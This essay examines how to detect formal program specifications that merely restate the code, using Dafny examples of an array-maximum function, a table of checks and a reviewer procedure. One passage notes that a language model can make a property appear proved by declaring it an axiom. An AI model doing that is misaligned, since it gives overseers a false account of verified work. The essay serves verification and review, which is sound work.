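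When the code is correct, human raters are needed to identify restatements, because a specification that restates the code can be equivalent to one that states the intent. For a sorting task, for example, the model sees either an insertion sort or a merge sort, chosen at random. Two raters then read the model's specification and both programs, without knowing which program the model saw. They record a match if the specification has the same starting case and branches as one of the programs, or if it requires something that only that program guarantees, such as returning the first matching index instead of the last in a search task. This method excludes tasks whose request prescribes the algorithm, such as MD5.

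The estimated rate is the share of specifications that match the program the model saw, minus the share that match the other program. If a model always specified sorting with an insertion sort, half of its specifications would match the program it saw and half would match the other, so the estimated rate would correctly be zero.

The raters' agreement needs care if restatements are rare. If each rater marks 5% of the specifications and they give the same label to 94%, that sounds impressive, but they would agree on 90.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

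κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, so 0.37 would mean the labelling rule needs more work. In the contest study, the automatic and human labels had a kappa between 0.51 and 0.57.

Sampling many tasks measures the rate of restatements more precisely than sampling many answers per task. If the true rate is about 10%, 400 independent specifications would measure it to within 3 percentage points. Ten answers to each of 40 tasks also make 400, but answers to the same task tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between answers to the same task is 0.5, the 400 answers give only as much precision as about 73 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 7 points.

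The study would need 9,600 specifications, one for each combination of 400 tasks, four prompt versions, three models, and two sets of instructions (one neutral and one that asks for the intended behaviour). Prasetya and colleagues collected the same number of postconditions. Much of the code already exists, because the contest study drew its programs from a public collection with multiple correct and incorrect solutions to each problem.

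Contest problems are still very different from ordinary use. Wayne found that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contain the word "Claude", and a random sample of those files would show what people keep. Raters could look for properties that merely repeat a definition, but they usually couldn't see the prompt or tell whether the code or the specification came first.

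## How can a restatement be detected?

A reviewer with one finished file can't run a study with hundreds of tasks, and most available checks test for something other than copying. Two versions of the array-maximum function show how the checks differ. One is correct, and the other starts the running maximum at 0. The specification for each version either requires the largest element or repeats the code's recursion, which is `MaxRec` for the correct code and `MaxRec0` for the faulty code.

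The verdicts below come from working through each check by hand. "Flagged" means the check reports a problem in either the code or the specification.

| Check | Correct code, largest element | Correct code, `MaxRec` | Faulty code, largest element | Faulty code, `MaxRec0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier acceptance | passes | passes | flagged | passes |
| Comparison with a correct reference | passes | passes | passes | flagged |
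| Tests with answers from the request | passes | passes | passes | flagged |
| Tests with answers from running the code | passes | passes | flagged | passes |
| Altered code, same specification | passes | passes | no verdict | passes |
| Postcondition names a specification function | flagged | passes | flagged | passes |
| Structural overlap with the code | passes | flagged | passes | flagged |
| Proof by unfolding alone | passes | flagged | passes | flagged |
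| Planted bug, specification rewritten | passes | flagged | passes | flagged |
| Another correct algorithm, same specification | passes | passes | passes | flagged |
| Another correct algorithm, specification rewritten | passes | flagged | passes | flagged |
| Independent properties | passes | passes | passes | flagged |
| Language model as judge | passes | flagged | passes | flagged |

Two of the checks have the writer start again from different code. Their verdicts depend on the assumption that a writer who produced `MaxRec` will transcribe any code they see, while one who specified the largest element will work from the request.

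### Checks that restatements pass

Checking whether the verifier accepts the code does not detect either restatement, because code always satisfies an accurate description of itself. The verifier rejects the faulty code only when the specification requires the largest element.

On non-empty arrays, a comparison with a correct reference passes `MaxRec` because the two are equivalent, and flags `MaxRec0` because it requires 0 for [−3, −1]. If the comparison also covers inputs that the preconditions exclude, as Wang and colleagues' does in VerusEval, it can flag `MaxRec` too, for a reason unrelated to copying. No result can equal an element of an empty array, so the reference accepts nothing there, while `m == MaxRec(a)` accepts the function's value and therefore does not imply the reference.

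Input-output tests give high scores to precise specifications, including restatements. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores a postcondition by the share of correct outputs it accepts and the share of altered outputs it rejects, and `MaxRec` gets full marks on both. `MaxRec0` also does unless the tests include an array of negative numbers whose expected output didn't come from the faulty code. If it did, the expected output is 0, and the test marks as wrong the specification that would have exposed the bug.

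*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) also evaluates specifications on test cases. It contrasts specifications with mechanical translations of code, which it describes as tied to one implementation. But it defines a good specification as one that every correct implementation satisfies and every incorrect one violates, and `MaxRec` meets that definition.

Altering the code while keeping the specification fixed can expose a weak specification, but a restatement passes this test because it rejects every altered version that returns a different result. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification weak if two programs can satisfy it but return different outputs for the same input. To show that a specification is strong, the tool calls the method twice on the same input and has Dafny prove from the postcondition alone that the results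 are equal. With `m == MaxRec0(a, a.Length)`, both results equal the same expression, so the proof is immediate, as it would be with any other function in place of `MaxRec0`.

If one of the alterations happens to repair the bug by changing `m := 0` to `m := a[0]`, Dafny rejects the repaired method, and the rejection counts as further evidence that the specification is strong. The faulty code with the right specification gets no verdict, because the tool only assesses methods that already verify. Silva and colleagues certified 3,910 Dafny methods, 587 of them as strong, and an accurate restatement would also be certified as strong. Under their definition, the `Find` specification that allows any matching index is weak, and the one that requires the first matching index is strong.

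Vempaty and colleagues require the postcondition to name a specification function. This check gives the wrong result for all four versions, because both restatements name one and the quantified conditions for the largest element don't. Moving those conditions into a predicate called `IsMax` would satisfy the check without changing their meaning. In an internal audit of their own system, Vempaty and colleagues found that about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the check, but they don't treat this figure as the share with bad specifications.

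Of these checks, only the correct reference and the tests based on the request catch `MaxRec0`. Both require someone to know the right answer without consulting the code.

### Measuring structural overlap

Plagiarism detectors for source code solve a similar problem, since a student who copies a program usually changes the names. To compare a specification with a loop in the same way, a tool could:

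1. Remove the contracts, invariants and other proof text from the code.
2. Rewrite the loop as a recursive function, since a specification function contains no loop.
3. Replace the names in both with placeholders.
4. Compare their syntax trees (the nested structure that a compiler builds from the text) or count the short sequences of symbols they share.

`MaxRec` and the loop body in `Max` both become "if x > b then x, otherwise b", where x is the next element and b is the largest so far. The intent-level specification has one comparison inside a "for all" and one equation inside a "there exists", so it shares very little with either.

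No published tool seems to do this for formal specifications. *A Minimal Executable Proof for Multi-Language Contract Traceability* (2026) points to two established tools that could handle the last step. DECKARD finds duplicated code by turning syntax trees into lists of numbers, and GumTree finds differences between two versions of a program's syntax tree. Both compare code with code, so someone would still have to build the translation from loops to recursion.

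The closest published measurement is for English specifications of circuits. In *VeriLadder*, Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik (2026) had a language model describe existing circuits written in Verilog, a hardware language. They accepted a description only if another model could build an equivalent circuit from it without seeing the original. A description could pass by repeating the code line by line, so they looked for copying in all 11,247 accepted descriptions. Only 0.7% contained Verilog syntax, and on average 0.25% of a description's four-word sequences appeared in the code.

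Rajabi and colleagues also compared the rebuilt circuits with the originals, expecting a copied description to lead to copied code. A method from the plagiarism detector MOSS, which counts shared sequences of five symbols after replacing names and numbers, gave a median similarity of 0.24. A syntax-tree measure called SimEval gave 0.84 for the same kind of comparison. A cut-off that suits one measure therefore won't work for the other, so they instead compare each score with the score for circuits built from the original instructions.

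The builder's habits also affect the result. When one model built five circuits from the same description, they were often nearly identical, with a median similarity of 1.0, while circuits from two different models had a median of 0.40. For a function as simple as `Max`, rebuilding would probably not distinguish the two specifications, because a model given either one is likely to write the same left-to-right scan.

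Overlap gives false positives on short definitions that have only one natural form, such as the if-then-else for the smaller of two numbers. It misses the relational version of the faulty `Max`, in which the copied 0 is hidden among quantifiers. Computing overlap should take very little time, since Vempaty and colleagues' check also walks through a syntax tree and takes under 10 milliseconds. The accuracy of overlap is unknown, because the *VeriLadder* comparison includes no descriptions known to be copies and so gives no error rates.

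### Testing whether unfolding is enough

The unfolding test examines the proof instead of the text. In Lean, if the code is a single expression, a reviewer can try reflexivity, which was enough for the array-counting task that Gloeckle and colleagues describe. Proving that a loop matches a recursion requires induction, so reflexivity fails even when one is a copy of the other.

A more general version hides what the operations mean. For example, a relation called `Beats`, with no definition or axioms, can replace `>` in both the code and the specification. The loop body becomes `if Beats(a[i], m) { m := a[i]; }`, and `MaxRec` uses `Beats` in the same place. The proof still succeeds because the loop and `MaxRec` make the same comparisons in the same order, whatever `Beats` means.

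The intent-level specification now requires that no element beat the result, and its proof fails. For example, on the array [rock, paper, scissors], the loop replaces rock with paper and then paper with scissors. It returns scissors, although rock beats scissors. The original proof works only because `>` puts numbers in order, a fact about maximums that a restatement never uses.

This test wrongly flags a summing loop checked against the ordinary recursive definition of a sum. That proof also survives when an unknown operation replaces addition, yet few people would specify a sum any other way. The test misses a restatement whose recursion starts from the other end of the array. On the same three elements, that recursion returns rock, so the proof fails, even though both versions give the same answer when adding numbers.

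Running the test takes a small edit and one call to the verifier. Dafny took 1.9 seconds on average in the experiments by Faria and colleagues, excluding timeouts. Nobody appears to have measured how often the test is right.

### Planting a bug

When a language model wrote the specification, a reviewer can find out whether it follows the code by changing the code:

1. Plant a bug and choose an input on which it changes the result.
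2. Give the altered code to the same model with the same prompt, several times. Do the same with the unaltered code, to see how much the answers vary anyway.
3. Check whether each new specification accepts the wrong result and rejects the right one.

For example, `Max` could have a bug where it starts its running maximum at 0. On the input [−3, −1], a specification that reproduces the bug accepts 0 and rejects the correct answer, −1.

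A badly chosen bug can make the test give the wrong result. Reversing the comparison in `Max`, for example, turns it into a correct minimum function. If the prompt contains neither a name nor a request, a specification of the minimum is a sensible reading of the code, and flagging it would be a mistake. An obvious bug can cause the opposite error, because the model may notice and correct it, pass the test, and still copy subtler mistakes.

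Faria and colleagues paid about 2.3 cents per call to use Claude Opus 4.5 on Dafny programs when they didn't ask for repairs. At that rate, twenty new specifications would cost less than 50 cents.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* comes closest to an accuracy test, covering the step that labels a specification as following a bug. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with human labels, though Cohen's kappa rises to between 0.67 and 0.72 when unclassified cases are excluded. The study used programs that already had bugs and didn't compare specifications written before and after a change, so the full test hasn't been tried.

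### Trying another correct algorithm

One way to detect a restatement is to check whether a different correct algorithm satisfies the same specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026) includes this check in its benchmark, using correct programs that reorder statements, move a helper's code into the main function, or use another algorithm. If the verifier rejects one of them, the specification is tied to one way of writing the code. The benchmark also uses incorrect programs, including the original bug, to test whether the specification is too weak. The largest of these collections has 62 programs.

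This exposes a `Find` specification that requires the first match, because a correct right-to-left scan violates it. It also exposes `MaxRec0`, but it can't expose `MaxRec`, because every correct maximum function satisfies `MaxRec`.

A rejection may mean only that the proof is incomplete. For example, Dafny needs an extra lemma to connect `MaxRec` with an algorithm that finds the maximum of each half of the array and returns the larger. A reviewer should therefore look for an input on which the correct code violates the specification.

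Faria and colleagues have a test for extra conditions that takes less work, since it needs no second algorithm. Alongside ordinary test assertions, they write some that Dafny should not be able to prove. One test searches [3, 2, 1, 3] for the number 3. Dafny should be able to prove that the result is 0 or 3, but not that it is 0. It did prove that the result was 0, because the specification required the first match. Assertions of this kind exposed all four specifications that differed from the expert's, and Claude corrected each one after seeing the error. The method detects an extra condition only if somebody thinks of an assertion that tests for it.

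The other way to use a second algorithm is to show it to the model and check whether the model's new specification follows it. This catches restatements of correct code as well as of faulty code. It gives a false positive if the model's style varies from one answer to the next, so it needs repeated runs, as the planted-bug test does.

Both uses fail if the second algorithm contains the same mistake. For example, a right-to-left scan that also starts at 0 satisfies `MaxRec0`. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a circuit-design tool, acknowledges this limit in its own method, which requires a fast program to match a reference program bit for bit. Its remedies are to solve small cases by brute force and to test on problems the developers didn't use during development. These checks revealed one mismatch that every development test had missed.

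Most of the work is in writing and proving the second program. *SpecGuardBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can turn English specifications into checks, includes at least one valid alternative program for each of its 291 specifications. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 cost $1.79 a task on this benchmark. Neither benchmark measures how well alternative programs detect copying.

### Proving independent properties

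The remaining option for a specification that restates the code is to prove that it means what the user wanted. For `MaxRec`, one lemma is enough:

```dafny
lemma MaxRecIsMax(a: array<int>, n: int)
  requires 1 <= n <= a.Length
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] <= MaxRec(a, n)
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < n && a[k] == MaxRec(a, n)
{
  if n > 1 { MaxRecIsMax(a, n - 1); }
}
```

The lemma calls itself on a shorter part of the array, which provides the induction hypothesis. The corresponding lemma for `MaxRec0` has no proof. This check doesn't detect copying. It rightly passes `MaxRec`, because once the lemma is proved, it doesn't matter where the recursion came from.

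Once the reviewer has written the properties from the request, Silva and colleagues' double call can show whether the list is complete. The reviewer replaces the postcondition with these properties and asks Dafny to prove that any two results that satisfy all of them are equal. For the maximum, "at least every element" fails this check alone but passes when combined with "equal to some element". The check only suits tasks with one right answer, because the proof should fail if the request allows several.

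The verifier must also prove the properties rather than assume them. *Beyond Basic Specifications?* (2026) explains that in ACSL, the C specification language, the verifier must prove a `lemma` but takes an `axiom` as true. A language model can therefore make any property appear to hold by declaring it an `axiom` instead of a `lemma`.

A missing proof doesn't show that a property is false, as Frama-C's failure on the growing diamond illustrates. False negatives come from incomplete lists of properties. Someone who proves only that a sorting function returns its elements in order won't notice if the function drops duplicates.

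This check takes the most work because it requires proofs. In Faria and colleagues' dataset, 56% of the programs needed extra proof steps beyond contracts and invariants. After adjusting for program length, each additional step in the expert's solution was associated with about 44% lower odds that a model could finish the annotations. There is no published accuracy figure for this check either, though it is unlikely to be wrong if the list is complete and the proof is valid.

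### Asking a language model

A language model can judge a specification in one call, for a few cents. Tan used one to score leakage before training. In *AuXSpec*, Wang and colleagues give the judge more specific instructions. It sees the problem description and the specification but no code, and it looks for two faults. An "enumerative" specification states the right condition but applies it to a list of candidates that it builds itself. A "tautological" one computes the answer through a recurrence, table, greedy rule or simulation that the problem doesn't prescribe. If the judge finds either fault, it also describes a better specification in up to three sentences, which a reviewer can compare with the request.

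By these rules, `MaxRec` is tautological, but MD5 is not, because a request for an MD5 checksum prescribes the procedure. The growing diamond is harder to classify, because a strict judge might flag its recursion even though it comes from the request. The relational version of the faulty `Max` could go undetected because it computes nothing, although a careful judge might ask where the condition `m >= 0` came from.

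No one seems to have published a comparison of either judge with human labels for copying. Human labels would need checking too, since people make mistakes even on the simpler question of whether a specification is strong or weak. Silva and colleagues found 20 errors in 218 hand-assigned labels, 19 of them weak specifications labelled as strong. They could settle those cases with a counterexample or a proof, but nothing comparable can settle whether a specification copies the code.

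### A procedure for reviewers

The steps below start with the ones that take the least effort, and they have the reviewer write down what the code should do before looking at it.

1. From the request alone, write down a few inputs and their right answers. Include an awkward case, such as an array of negative numbers, and list every acceptable answer if there are several.
2. Read each condition in the postcondition and find the words in the request that call for it. Ask about any condition that has none, such as `m >= 0`.
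3. If the postcondition uses a specification function, check whether the request or a published standard prescribes that procedure. If so, compare the function with that source and run it on any published examples.
4. Check the answers from step 1 against the specification. Also try to prove a wrong answer, such as `m == 0` for [−3, −1]. If Dafny succeeds, the specification is wrong.
5. Now open the code. If the specification function follows it step by step and no outside source prescribes the procedure, ask for lemmas that state what the request wants. Make sure that they have proofs and don't rest on axioms or assumptions.
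6. If the lemmas say everything the request does, make them the postcondition and keep the recursive function as a proof aid.
7. If nobody can supply the lemmas, have a person or a model that hasn't seen the code write a new specification from the request. Verify the code against that one, and investigate any failure before changing either.
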